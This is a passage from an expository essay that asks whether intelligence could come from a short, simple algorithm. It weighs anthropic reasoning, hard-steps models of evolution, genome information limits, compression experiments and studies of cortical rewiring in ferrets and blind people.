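Both assumptions have problems. Self-indication leads to very strong conclusions about biology from almost no biological evidence. As Shulman and Bostrom note, anyone who accepts it and gives even a tiny probability to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that they exist. Nor does it support the hypotheses on which intelligence evolves most easily, because it counts only observers who see what we see. We arrived 4.5 billion years into our planet's history and have found no other intelligent life.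 Few observers would be in that position if intelligence evolved quickly nearly everywhere, so self-indication might favour a middling difficulty.

### What the other animals add

Under self-sampling, useful evidence has to come from things that our own existence doesn't guarantee. It guarantees that the human line became intelligent, but not that crows or octopuses became clever. Suppose that, once animals have simple nervous systems, the chance that some line outside our ancestry evolves flexible tool use is 0.5 on one hypothesis and one in a billion on another. Seeing a crow make a tool then multiplies the odds in favor of the first hypothesis by 500 million, even for someone who rejects self-indication.

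This avoids the observer problem only for the period in which the lineages evolved separately. Crows, octopuses and humans all inherited neurons from a common ancestor, and the evolution of neurons could have been extremely lucky. That ancestor may also have had some obscure feature that made later brains easy to build. Shulman and Bostrom compare this with eyes, which evolved separately in many lineages but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same regulatory genes, inherited from a common ancestor.

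The difficulty of evolving from crow-level to human-level intelligence is also uncertain. Slides by Shulman that MIRI hosts set out three possibilities: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from simple nervous systems, the step up from animals like crows and chimpanzees is the hard one, or observer selection gave us a common ancestor whose brain was unusually easy to extend. The second possibility would be true if animal brains use methods that don't scale, just as a chess program's methods don't carry over to most other tasks.

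Humans drove many species extinct and took over the role of dominant tool user. If the first technological species usually prevents a second, its members will find themselves alone whether the step from crow to human was easy or hard. In that case, the fact that the step happened only once doesn't show that it was hard.

### Hard steps

The timing of evolution also gives some evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that humans had appeared roughly halfway through the Sun's 10-billion-year life. He saw no reason why the time intelligence typically takes to evolve should match the lifetime of a star. If it usually took much less time, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took far longer, intelligence would evolve on only a few planets, by luck and often late, much as it did here. Carter therefore concluded that intelligence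 is improbable.

His model says that evolution had to pass through several *hard steps* in order, each with a small, constant chance of happening per year. If step i would take a_i years on average, and each a_i is much longer than the available time T, the chance of completing n steps is about

T^n / (n! × a_1 × a_2 × … × a_n).

On the planets that succeed, the steps fall like n random points in the interval from 0 to T. The average gap between them and the average time left over at the end therefore both equal T/(n+1), no matter how hard each step was. Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. A lock that would normally take a million years takes only 0.2 or 0.3 of an hour in the attempts that succeed, because the other attempts ran out of time.

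The timing of our arrival limits how much of our history luck can explain. If intelligence requires n hard steps, each unlikely to occur within a planet's habitable lifetime T, the fraction of successful planets that finish by time t is (t/T)^n. Hanson calculated that with seven hard steps and 1.1 billion habitable years remaining on Earth, 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as we did. With a hundred hard steps, the fraction would be about one in five billion. Carter first proposed only one or two, the origin of the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain, but considered a larger number in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step is likely to have occurred since our line split from the chimpanzees'.

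However, the timing can't reveal every kind of luck. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson and three co-authors, also allows for "try-once" steps, which succeed or fail immediately with no second chance. If the first nervous systems on most planets can't be extended, and they fill the niches where better ones might have arisen, those planets never produce a civilisation. A planet whose first nervous systems could be extended would be lucky, but it would show no unusual delay.

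In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances*, February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They examine five candidates: the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between these average about 0.84 billion years and are fairly even, as Carter's model predicts. Each candidate also seems to have happened only once, which people usually take as a sign that it was improbable.

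But an event can also look unique because rival lineages died out without leaving recognisable fossils, or because the first arrival may have taken the available niches and kept others out. For instance, biologists long thought that complex cells had turned a captured bacterium into a permanent photosynthetic organ only once, in the ancestor of plants and many algae, until they found an amoeba that did something similar about 100 million years ago. It has only three known species, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would not know about them.

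Mills and colleagues also offer a different explanation for why we arrived late. Humans need at least 53–59% of today's oxygen level to live permanently, and the atmosphere reached that reliably only about 400 million years ago. On this account, we arrived late because the planet oxygenated slowly, not because a lucky mutation took a long time to occur. They don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their account works only if oxygenation itself was reasonably likely.

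Suppose their window opened 400 million years ago and will stay open for another billion years. If one hard step had remained when it opened, about 29% of successful planets would have finished as early as we did (0.4 divided by 1.4). With three hard steps, only about 2% would have. Carter's formula therefore gives some reason to think that few hard steps separate early land animals from us, though even one would be enough to make intelligence very rare.

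### Robust is not the same as simple

Intelligence could be a robust target without being simple, because a smooth evolutionary path to it doesn't require a short algorithm. Shulman and Bostrom's easy scenario combines robustness with simplicity, since it explains a smooth path by the existence of "many simple, easily-discoverable algorithms for intelligence".

Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, by an estimate that Mills and colleagues cite, and some of those lineages evolved camera eyes, with a lens in front of a light-sensitive sheet. In 1994 Dan-Eric Nilsson and Susanne Pelger modelled the path from a flat patch of light-sensitive cells to a camera eye. They divided it into 1,829 changes of 1%, each of which sharpened the image, and estimated that selection could complete it in under 400,000 generations. Yet a working camera eye is intricate, with a graded lens, muscles to focus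 it and a retina of specialised cells, so its repeated evolution shows that the path is accessible and that seeing is useful, not that the eye is simple. Conversely, a wheel on an axle is a very simple machine, but no animal has evolved one to roll on.

There is a real connection between the two ideas, but it's weaker than the slide suggests. If a search in a given environment produces a particular design with probability p, the earlier bound on description length becomes

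K(design) ≤ K(search and environment) + log₂(1/p) + c.

A design that appears in half of all reruns of evolution takes only one extra bit to specify, because chance contributed almost none of its information. The environment can still contribute much of it, as the wall did for the random string in the modified weasel program.

Intelligence could also be complex and not robust. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a post on LessWrong, imagines a mind with an easy module, which selection improved step by step, and a hard module, which contains most of the complexity and appeared in one enormous stroke of luck. Observer selection makes this logically possible, because in a large enough universe such luck will happen somewhere, and the resulting minds will be there to observe it. But it's hard to believe as biology, because nearly every human ability has some precursor in other animals, which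 is what we would expect if selection built on existing abilities.

Someone who believes in a simple core has a good reply to the example of eyes. Octopuses and crows live in very different environments and inherited little from their common ancestor beyond basic neurons. Whatever else their brains have in common must reflect something that both environments require, and the algorithm for it could be quite short. Neuroscientists have some candidates for these common features. In the part of the octopus brain that handles long-term memory, incoming fibres fan out to millions of tiny neurons, whose signals converge on far fewer large ones. Insects have a similar layout in a structure they use for learning, and so do vertebrates in the cerebellum. Birds and mammals also have similar circuits built from different cells, which supports the same argument.

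This is the best argument for simplicity from convergence, but the overlap between designs can only shrink as we compare more of them, whether or not the parts outside it matter. Birds, bats and insects share little more than the principles of lift, and none of them could fly on those alone. Octopuses and crows might likewise share a small core while each depends on a lot of machinery the other lacks. Comparing animals can suggest what belongs in the core, but to find out whether the core is enough, someone would have to build a learner from it alone.

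## How much of a mind can a genome specify?

Whatever evolution built into the human learner must reach each child through a fertilised egg, and a human egg differs from a chimpanzee's mostly in its DNA. The genome has a known size, so it seems to set an upper limit on how complex the innate part of a mind can be, however selection produced it.

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four chemical letters, which takes two bits to specify, so the whole sequence comes to 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes.

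A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the human genome. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, counts 10^11 neurons with at least a thousand connections each. Picking one connection's target out of 10^11 neurons takes log₂(10^11), or about 37, bits. All 10^14 connections would then take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, so a table with a yes or no for every pair takes about 90,000 bits, and the worm's genome can hold 200 million.

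So the human genome must encode rules for growing a brain rather than a list of its connections. Such rules can be very short. Zador notes that "connect to your four nearest neighbours" is enough to wire up a grid of any size, although a grid is a very simple network.

The gap doesn't show that the actual rules are simple. The figure of 3.7 × 10^15 bits is the length of a list, not a description length, and much of the list is either learned or accidental. Identical twins can both think even though their wiring differs. We can infer only that the genome leaves most of the details to growth, experience and chance.

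Much of the genome may also do nothing useful. Peck and Waxman (2025) report in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* that at least 7% of the genome is under purifying selection, meaning small changes there usually reduce fitness. That 7% comes to 49 megabytes, enough for the text of about 80 books, though they call this estimate naive.

In a hypothetical genome of 5 million random letters, the effect of every letter depends on all the others. Selection improves the genome one letter at a time and gets stuck after about ln(3 × 5,000,000), or 17, improvements, when any further single change would reduce fitness. Every letter is then under purifying selection, so by the counting method selection contributed 10 million bits, even though all but about 17 letters are as random as they were at the start. Real genomes aren't this extreme, but some of the 49 megabytes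 could be frozen accident of this sort, which a differently built brain wouldn't need.

### The difference from a chimpanzee

In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen tries to isolate the part of the genome that makes us human. He takes human and chimpanzee DNA to differ at 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits, and assumes for the sake of argument that half of this concerns the brain. The resulting 125 million bits are equivalent to about 25 million words of English. A coarse description of the brain's wiring, with ten numbers for each connection, takes about 7 × 10^16 bits, which is about half a billion times as many.

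This comparison sets the *difference* between a human brain and a chimpanzee's against the whole of a human brain. Nielsen recognises that a human brain also needs the genes it shares with a chimpanzee's, but he guesses that the most interesting principles are in the part that differs. Using the whole genome instead of the difference reduces the factor to about 12 million.

The figure of 125 million is also out of date. Earlier ape genomes had gaps in their most repetitive regions. In *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*, Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025) filled almost all of these gaps and found that 12.5–27.3% of an ape genome doesn't line up one-to-one with another's. The range covers several species, but even its lower end is about 375 million base pairs, three times Nielsen's figure. Under his other assumptions, the brain's share would rise to 375 million bits.

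But the extra letters contain much less information than their number suggests, because many of them are repeats. A duplicated stretch of DNA can be described by three positions: where the original starts, where it ends and where the copy goes. Each position takes about 32 bits, so the total is under 100 bits however long the stretch is, plus a little for each later change to the copy. Some of these duplications may matter a great deal. Yoo and colleagues list several human-specific genes linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex, including SRGAP2C and NOTCH2NL, both of which arose as copies of older genes.

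Most of the remaining differences are probably neutral. DNA copying makes about one error per 100 million letters per generation, or 30 per genome, and neutral mutations spread to the whole population at the same average rate as they arise in each genome. Yoo and colleagues date the split from chimpanzees to 5.5–6.3 million years ago, roughly 250,000 generations. Over that time, chance alone would have changed about 7.5 million letters in the human lineage and a similar number in the chimpanzee lineage.

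### How fast selection adds information

A better way to estimate what selection built is to calculate how much information it can add in a generation. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one in eight, which adds at most 3 bits. If half survive to breed, it adds at most one bit.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura worked out an early version of this limit in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961). He measured the information in a genetic change by how unlikely the change would be to happen by chance. If a variant carried by one gene copy in a million takes over the population, the gain is log₂(1,000,000), or about 20 bits. J. B. S. Haldane had already shown that the number of deaths needed to spread a variant doesn't depend on how strongly selection favours it. According to *The contribution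 of statistical physics to evolutionary biology* (2011), Kimura pointed out that this number corresponds exactly to the information gained. From his estimate of these deaths, the gain works out at about 0.29 bits per generation, and he put the total since the start of the Cambrian period, 500 million years ago, at around 100 million bits.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022), Robert Worden defends a similar limit, which he first derived in 1995. If each couple has N offspring on average, a species can gain no more than about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. He counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For example, a population that goes from half blue-eyed and half brown-eyed to entirely blue-eyed has gained one bit.

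At one bit per generation, 250,000 generations give 250,000 bits, or about 31 kilobytes. This is roughly the information in a short novel, and 500 times less than Nielsen's original figure. Those bits have to cover changes to skin, feet, digestion and disease resistance as well as the brain. The estimate is far below the sequence difference because neutral changes don't count towards it. If each favoured variant takes 20 bits, 250,000 bits are enough for about 12,500 of them, whereas millions of letters changed by chance.

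The one-bit rate is a rough assumption. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's blog post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) suggested that only two of every eight to twelve humans conceived used to survive, counting lost pregnancies and infant deaths. If selection caused all of those deaths, the rate would be 2 to 2.6 bits per generation and the total up to about 80 kilobytes. But many deaths are due to chance, which lowers the rate. In Worden's example, a 40-bit improvement arrives in ten stages, each raising fitness by 2%. Each stage takes about 130 generations to spread, so the overall rate is only 0.03 bits per generation.

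A more serious challenge comes from the physicist David MacKay, whose 1999 paper Worden was answering. MacKay imagined a genome of G letters, each either good or bad, with fitness equal to the number of good ones. Without sex, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. With sex, the number of good letters varies among the offspring by roughly √G. Removing the worse half raises the average by a similar amount, and recombination then recreates the variation for the next generation. For a genome of 100 million bits, the gain is on the order of 10,000 bits per generation. At that rate, our 250,000 bits would take about 25 generations, so the speed of selection would hardly limit the brain.

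Worden objects that fitness isn't a sum. A chain of chemical reactions fails if any one enzyme fails, so the contributions at least multiply. This is right about biology, but it doesn't refute MacKay's model. The model removes the worse half of each generation, so only the ranking matters, and ranking individuals by a product of positive numbers is the same as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms. The model would fail if variants helped in combination with some genes and did harm in combination with others.

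The disagreement therefore depends on how far useful changes rely on each other. If each of Worden's ten stages is useful alone, sex allows them to spread at the same time and combine in later descendants, but if each needs the one before, they have to spread one after another. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, proved a general bound on how fast selection can accumulate information, and found that it does so most efficiently when it acts weakly on each of many sites. Many human traits do depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, which gives MacKay some support. One bit per generation looks like a sensible guess for machinery whose parts have to fit together, but it isn't a proven maximum.

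In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky tried to use the speed limit to work out how much of a genome selection could maintain. He reasoned that each harmful mutation eventually leads to one death. With one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million letters, selection could protect only about 100 million letters, or 25 megabytes. The simulation he wrote to check this gave a different result. A second version, by the computer scientist Wei Dai, suggested that with sexual reproduction the entire genome could be meaningful. Yudkowsky withdrew the 25-megabyte figure but still thought that about one bit per generation fitted the observed pace of evolution. The 7% of the genome under purifying selection, about 210 million letters, also exceeds his limit.

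In the comments on that post, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different problem. He imagined a programmer who chooses only K bits of a program, while the rest are random or follow from earlier bits. Far more than K bits of the finished program could affect what it does. Similarly, a limit on what selection contributed doesn't limit how long a description of the result has to be.

If selection contributed only 250,000 bits, then the same process of mutation and inheritance *without* selection would produce a mind as good as ours at least once in 2^250,000 runs. A computer replaying that process from our common ancestor with chimpanzees, using pseudorandom numbers, should need a seed of only about 250,000 bits to produce one. So *some* mind as good as ours would have a short description relative to that ancestor, even if our own genome doesn't. This assumes that pseudorandom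 numbers work as well as real chance, which nobody has proved. Also, no engineer could ever find the seed.

### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from a clever learning algorithm, because many animals are competent long before they could have learned much. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs its own species' kind. The genome is too small to list the brain's connections, so it has to store these abilities in compressed form, as wiring rules. Zador calls this the *genomic bottleneck*, and suggests that it helps by favouring general rules over ones that fit only particular circumstances.

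Zador's own account makes the bottleneck harder to use as evidence for a simple general learner. He expects the rules to be short but to encode a lot of particular knowledge about spiders' webs and burrows. He also notes that the marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times larger than ours. A vertebrate cell can therefore carry far more DNA than a human cell does, so our 750 megabytes is not a hard physical limit that forced evolution to compress.

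Zador and his colleagues later tested the idea with artificial networks in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024). They used a large network that performs a task and a much smaller "genomic" network that generates the large network's weights. Every neuron in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them.

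The two networks train in turns. The large one trains briefly on its task, and then the small one trains to reproduce the resulting weights. The large network starts again from this imperfect copy, and the cycle repeats, 500 times for handwritten digits. The final test is how well the large network performs with weights generated entirely by the small one, before any further training.

| Task | Compression | Score before further training | Score of an ordinary trained network |
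|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs in ten categories | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| BeamRider, a video game | about 3,500-fold | Close to trained level | Trained level |
| HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal | 4.9-fold | Close to trained level | Trained level |

Random guessing would score 10% on the digits and photographs. Shuffling the generated digit-recognition weights lowered the score to that level, so the small network had captured how the weights were arranged and not just their typical sizes.

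The results for transfer to new tasks were mixed. Networks that started with compressed weights from the digit task learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than networks starting from scratch. Compressed weights from the photograph task helped with house numbers as much as the full weights did, with 92 times fewer parameters. The benefit came from the early layers, which respond to simple visual features. The network reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes through the data when only the compressed first layer was transferred, compared with 4.8 for the uncompressed layer. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. The compressed HalfCheetah also adapted faster to a 50% increase in gravity, because it had learned to run normally, while many uncompressed versions had learned to slide on their backs or tumble.

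So compression can favour general structure when there is some to find. But the compressed photograph networks started from a higher score on their original task and then improved along the same curve as any other network, so they did not learn faster. The small genome mostly stored skill at the task that had been learned before the compression, rather than a better way of learning.

The compression factors are also far below the several hundred thousand that Zador's figures for the human brain require. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that the smallest possible genomic network grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons, so bigger networks could allow much greater compression. This means enough labels would fit, but it doesn't guarantee that the resulting brain would work. Unlike evolution, their method writes what the large network learned back into the genome. A later version,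 described in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), makes the decoding less rigid by storing a probability distribution for each weight and sampling from it.

### What the count leaves out

A genome does nothing by itself. It needs a cell to read it, chemistry to fold its proteins, and usually a mother. *The Genomic Code* (2024), by Kevin Mitchell and Nick Cheney, compares the genome to the compressed code inside an image-generating network, which development decodes with some randomness. Anyone measuring such a system would have to count the decoder too, just as a page of machine-learning code depends on the libraries it calls. So the full bound is

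K(newborn brain) ≤ K(genome) + K(egg and womb) + K(laws of chemistry) + K(chance events) + c.

The extra terms may matter less than they first appear to. Genes encode most of the machinery in the egg and the womb, so the genome already contains much of its description. The laws of chemistry follow from a fairly short set of physical equations, and nobody adjusted them to produce minds. But using them to simulate a whole growing brain would take far too much computation. An engineer would need a faster model of development, and nobody knows how long that program would be.

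The surroundings also contribute. *Genomic Bottleneck, Neural Scaling, and the Emergence of Intelligence* (2024) describes the genome's rules as producing a brain through growth and through adjustments that depend on neural activity and experience. Zador gives the example of place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Young rats form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the map's contents come from the place. Information that a growing brain picks up this way doesn't have to fit in the genome, but it also isn't part of the starting learner. It therefore adds to what is learned without raising the limit on what can be innate.

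A harder problem for believers in a simple algorithm is that the upper limit set by the genome is very high. Nielsen's standard for a really short program was a thousand lines of code, which is 40 kilobytes at 40 characters a line and one byte a character.

| What the estimate covers | Size | Lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Whole human genome | 750 megabytes | 19 million |
| Sites under purifying selection (Peck and Waxman) | 49 megabytes | 1.2 million |
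| All genetic information gained since the Cambrian (Kimura) | 12.5 megabytes | 310,000 |
| Design of any animal brain (Worden) | 1.25 megabytes | 31,000 |
| Everything selected since the chimpanzee split, at one bit per generation | 31 kilobytes | 800 |

Worden calculates his figure for a brain by assuming 100 million generations since the Cambrian and a tenth of a bit for the brain in each. Only the figure in the last row is within Nielsen's thousand lines, and it leaves out all the machinery that humans share with chimpanzees.

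None of these figures limits what a person can learn. The same 750-megabyte genome can produce someone who knows how to navigate by the stars or someone who knows tax law.

A small genome also does not favour one method over many. Even Worden's limit of 1.25 megabytes would leave room for more than a thousand separate one-kilobyte routines, so it is compatible with both the ensemble hypothesis and the compact one. We need evidence about how the brain is organised to choose between them.

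## Is the human brain one general learner or many special-purpose parts?

Minsky based his case for many methods partly on the brain's hundreds of differently built regions. In a reply to reviewers of *The Society of Mind*, quoted in Nielsen's *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, he added that many of these regions demonstrably handle different mental activities. He concluded that words like "intelligence" stand for complicated assemblies of machinery. Nielsen also notes that evolutionary psychologists have found behaviours common to every culture, including music, dance, pronouns, swear words and a taboo on incest between mother and son. If a behaviour appears everywhere and depends on the same patch of brain in everyone, it's natural to suspect that genes built the patch for that behaviour.

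Universals are fairly weak evidence, because people everywhere share many circumstances as well as genes. Everyone needs a short way to refer to someone already mentioned, so pronouns could be universal even if nobody has a gene for them. And many of Minsky's regions are small clusters of cells deep in the brain that control functions like breathing and hunger. Hardly anyone claims those are all copies of one design. The serious disagreement is about the neocortex, the brain's outer sheet.

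### Too many options and too little time

Cosmides and Tooby went further than Minsky and argued that evolution could hardly have produced anything but special-purpose parts. They describe the mind as a "crowded zoo" of evolved programs, each for a job such as recognising faces, foraging, choosing a mate or watching for predators.

The first is about the number of options. An animal that chooses among 100 actions every minute has 100^60, or 10^120, possible sequences of actions in an hour. Nearly all of them are useless or fatal, and a learner with no assumptions about its problem has no reason to try the good ones first.

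The second is about feedback. Children of a brother and sister have a higher risk of inherited disorders, but nobody could learn this from experience in time to benefit, because it would require comparing many children of siblings with many children of unrelated partners. Natural selection can respond to such a pattern because it acts on thousands of families over many generations.

The argument about feedback shows that genes have to supply some of an animal's goals or aversions. The argument about options rules out only a learner with no useful bias. AlphaZero also faces a vast number of possibilities in chess, yet it plays well without any special routine for endgames or pawn structure. An inborn aversion to sex with people one grew up with would solve the incest problem without a separate inborn program for every other problem.

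### Losing faces, and narrowing to them

Face recognition is probably the best-known example of a special-purpose part. Damage to certain regions towards the back and underside of the brain can cause prosopagnosia, in which people can't tell faces apart but still recognise most objects. A few patients have the reverse problem. In 1997 Morris Moscovitch and colleagues described a man, C.K., who recognised faces normally after a head injury but struggled with everyday objects. Prosopagnosia alone might only mean that faces are harder to recognise than other objects because they look so similar, but that wouldn't explain C.K. The two abilities must therefore depend on partly separate machinery in adults.

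That machinery could still be learned. Damage to a nearby region can take away the ability to read while leaving speech intact, and this region lies in about the same place in most readers. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, and until recently most people couldn't read, so evolution can't have built a region for it. A brain region can therefore have a specialised job, a predictable position and a characteristic deficit when damaged, and still have acquired the job through experience.

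Infants also become more specialised as they grow, which psychologists call perceptual narrowing. In a study published in 2007, David Kelly and colleagues tested white infants aged three, six and nine months with African, Middle Eastern, Chinese and white faces. They showed each infant one face repeatedly, then showed it beside a new one, and took longer looking at the new face as a sign that the infant recognised the old one. At three months the infants recognised faces from all four groups, at six months only Chinese and white faces, and at nine months only white faces. Six-month-olds can also tell individual monkeys apart about as well as individual people, while nine-month-olds are better with people.

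In *Is General Intelligence "Compact"?*, DragonGod treats both findings as strong evidence against a general algorithm for perception, arguing that a truly general face recogniser wouldn't lose the ability to recognise some kinds of faces. Perception is also much older than abstract reasoning, so evolution has had longer to refine it. If even perception is narrow, DragonGod argues, then narrow methods may be the best that our universe allows. DragonGod also says that people get good at chess, typing or the saxophone by growing dedicated circuits, and concludes that whatever is general in us is mainly a procedure for producing narrow methods.

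But this narrowing looks more like the result of learning than of an inborn, special-purpose part. The youngest infants can tell apart the widest range of faces, and that range narrows to the kinds they see most. Olivier Pascalis and colleagues tested this in 2005 by giving parents picture books of monkey faces to show their babies between six and nine months of age. Those babies could still tell monkeys apart at nine months. The narrowing is evidence that adults lack a general face recogniser, but it is little evidence against a general method for *learning* to recognise faces.

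DragonGod's wider argument is that ensemble brains are evidence for the ensemble hypothesis, because we would expect to find them more often if it were true. Suppose evolution always produces an ensemble if the hypothesis is true, and gets stuck with an ensemble in half the cases where a compact design exists. Observing an ensemble then only doubles the odds in favour of the hypothesis. If a short learning procedure normally grows specialised parts, adult brains would look like ensembles whether or not the hypothesis is true, and the odds would barely change.

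### One sheet with many jobs

The case for a common learner goes back to the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle. In 1957 he reported that when he pushed an electrode straight down through the touch area of a cat's cortex, the cells along its path responded to the same kind of stimulus. In a 1978 essay, he proposed that the whole neocortex consists of such columns, repeated with minor variations. On this view, an area becomes visual or auditory mainly because of what it connects to, and every area does roughly the same thing with its input.

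The areas aren't identical. Korbinian Brodmann had already divided the cortex into dozens of areas in 1909, by looking at their layers under a microscope. The layer that receives most sensory input is thick in the primary visual cortex and barely visible in the motor cortex. The variations could be cheap to describe, though. If one basic circuit covers the whole sheet, then

K(newborn cortex) ≤ K(basic circuit) + K(settings for each area) + K(wiring between areas) + c.

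One widely used map has 180 areas in each hemisphere. If each area needed 1,000 bits of settings, all 180 would take 180,000 bits, or about 22 kilobytes, a little over half the length of Nielsen's thousand-line program. The 1,000-bit figure is invented, but the calculation shows that areas can differ visibly and still have a short description. The description would be long only if each area needed its own algorithm.

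In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015), Jacob Cannell argues that the brain is a general learner. It starts with a prior (an inductive bias), an initial set of goals and a general learning algorithm, then develops its own programs from experience. Cannell proposes that all significant mental algorithms are learned, except for the machinery for learning and reward, a rough layout and a small library of simple inborn circuits. He compares cortical areas to general-purpose processors and suggests that the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, route information between them.

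Cannell admits that inborn skills can be built into the prior, but he expects the prior to be tiny compared with what the machine learns. He also warns that practical learning machines are too complex to reduce to a few lines of mathematics. So even a strong supporter of one general learner doesn't claim that its program would be very short.

### Seeing with the auditory cortex

Cannell's most striking evidence comes from Mriganka Sur's laboratory at MIT. The researchers removed the normal inputs to the auditory thalamus of newborn ferrets, which relays signals from the ears to the cortex. Fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus instead, and it passed their signals on to the primary auditory cortex.

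Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared this rewired cortex in four ferrets with the visual cortex of three normal ones. Cells in a normal visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at particular angles, and cells that respond to similar angles are grouped in patches. Patches for all the different angles meet at points called pinwheels. The researchers showed the animals striped patterns at various angles, imaged the surface of the cortex to see which parts became active, and recorded from single cells.

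| | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal visual cortex |
|---|---|---|
| How sharply cells prefer one angle | About the same | About the same |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| Patches for a single angle | Larger, less regular | Smaller, evenly spaced |
| Clusters of cells linked to one injected spot | 12 | 12 |

A normal auditory cortex had only four such clusters per injection. The visual input had therefore changed the wiring inside the cortex, which the surgeons never touched. But the result was not a normal visual cortex, and Sur told MIT News that the rewired cortex had "less graceful organization".

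In a second experiment, Sur's laboratory rewired one side of the brain and trained ferrets to respond differently to lights and sounds. When a light appeared where only the rewired pathway could detect it, the ferrets gave the response they had learned for lights. They could also distinguish coarse stripes from fine ones, though less sharply than with normal vision. Nielsen warns that the experiments tested only very gross aspects of sight. Cannell's summary, that auditory cortex can become visual cortex just by receiving visual data, is too strong.

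The neuroscientists Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, doubt that even this counts as a change of function. They say that an area has truly reorganised only if it receives a new kind of input, performs a computation that it doesn't perform in a normal brain, and thereby contributes to behaviour. The ferrets' auditory cortex clearly received new input. It also mattered to behaviour, because destroying it abolished their response to lights on the rewired side. But detecting a light doesn't require the map of angles, so nobody has shown that the ferrets used the apparently new computation. Makin and Krakauer prefer the explanation that Sur's group itself suggested, that the primary sensory areas all do similar things to whatever input they get.

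This explanation counts against treating the rewiring as proof of unlimited flexibility, but it supports Mountcastle's hypothesis. If the auditory and visual areas already ran the same algorithm, the auditory area wouldn't have to change it to process visual input. The objection matters more for the rest of the cortex. Makin and Krakauer point out that nobody knows whether the experiment would have worked if the visual input had gone to the prefrontal cortex, which has a different architecture.

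### What blind people do with their visual cortex

People who are blind from birth have an intact visual cortex with no visual input, and it responds to touch, sound and language instead. One early experiment used magnetic pulses to disrupt activity at the back of the head while blind people read Braille, and their errors doubled. Makin and Krakauer are wary of this result because the disruption was worse than when the pulses targeted the brain's touch area for the reading hand, and because the pulses can affect regions some distance away.

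Their main objection is that many "visual" areas seem to keep their usual functions in blind people. One area that responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people responds to the feel of a model hand in blind people. Other areas that normally track visual motion respond to moving sounds. Some of these responses also appear in weaker form in sighted people, so blindness may only strengthen connections that everyone has.

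Experiments on deaf cats gave a similar result. One area of a cat's auditory cortex normally helps locate sounds. When researchers switched off this area on one side of the brain by cooling it, cats deafened early in life almost completely stopped turning towards visual targets on the opposite side, while hearing cats still turned towards them. The area seems to have kept its role in locating things but switched from hearing to vision. Cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on the deaf cats' vision. Cooling a visual area stopped both groups from turning towards the targets, so the auditory area hadn't replaced the visual one.

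However, some of the new jobs look nothing like seeing. The review *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes parts of the visual cortex that, in people born blind, respond more strongly to grammatically complicated sentences and harder arithmetic. People with stronger responses to complicated sentences also understand them better. Xiao and colleagues accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation in the strict sense, but they doubt that strengthening existing inputs can explain responses this selective. They don't claim that anyone has proved a new computation exists.

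Saccone, Tian and Bedny (2024) argue the opposing view in *Developing cortex is functionally pluripotent*. They hold that young cortex can take on a broad range of jobs, and that its connections and early experience determine which ones it gets. If areas keep their jobs, a blind person's visual cortex should connect to the rest of the brain much as a sighted person's does. If areas take new jobs, it should be more strongly tied to the networks for language and control. Xiao and colleagues find evidence of both, since the visual cortex keeps traces of its map of the visual field even in people born without eyes, but is also more strongly coupled to frontal and language networks.

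Brain scans of newborns make the question harder to answer. In *Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks*, Tian, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured which brain regions' activity rose and fell together at rest in 475 infants about two weeks old, 30 blind adults and 50 sighted adults. In sighted adults, the secondary visual areas were more closely coupled to the areas for touch, movement and hearing than to the prefrontal cortex. In blind adults, they were more closely coupled to the prefrontal cortex. The infants resembled the blind adults in this respect, but the coupling of their primary visual cortex fell between that of the two adult groups.

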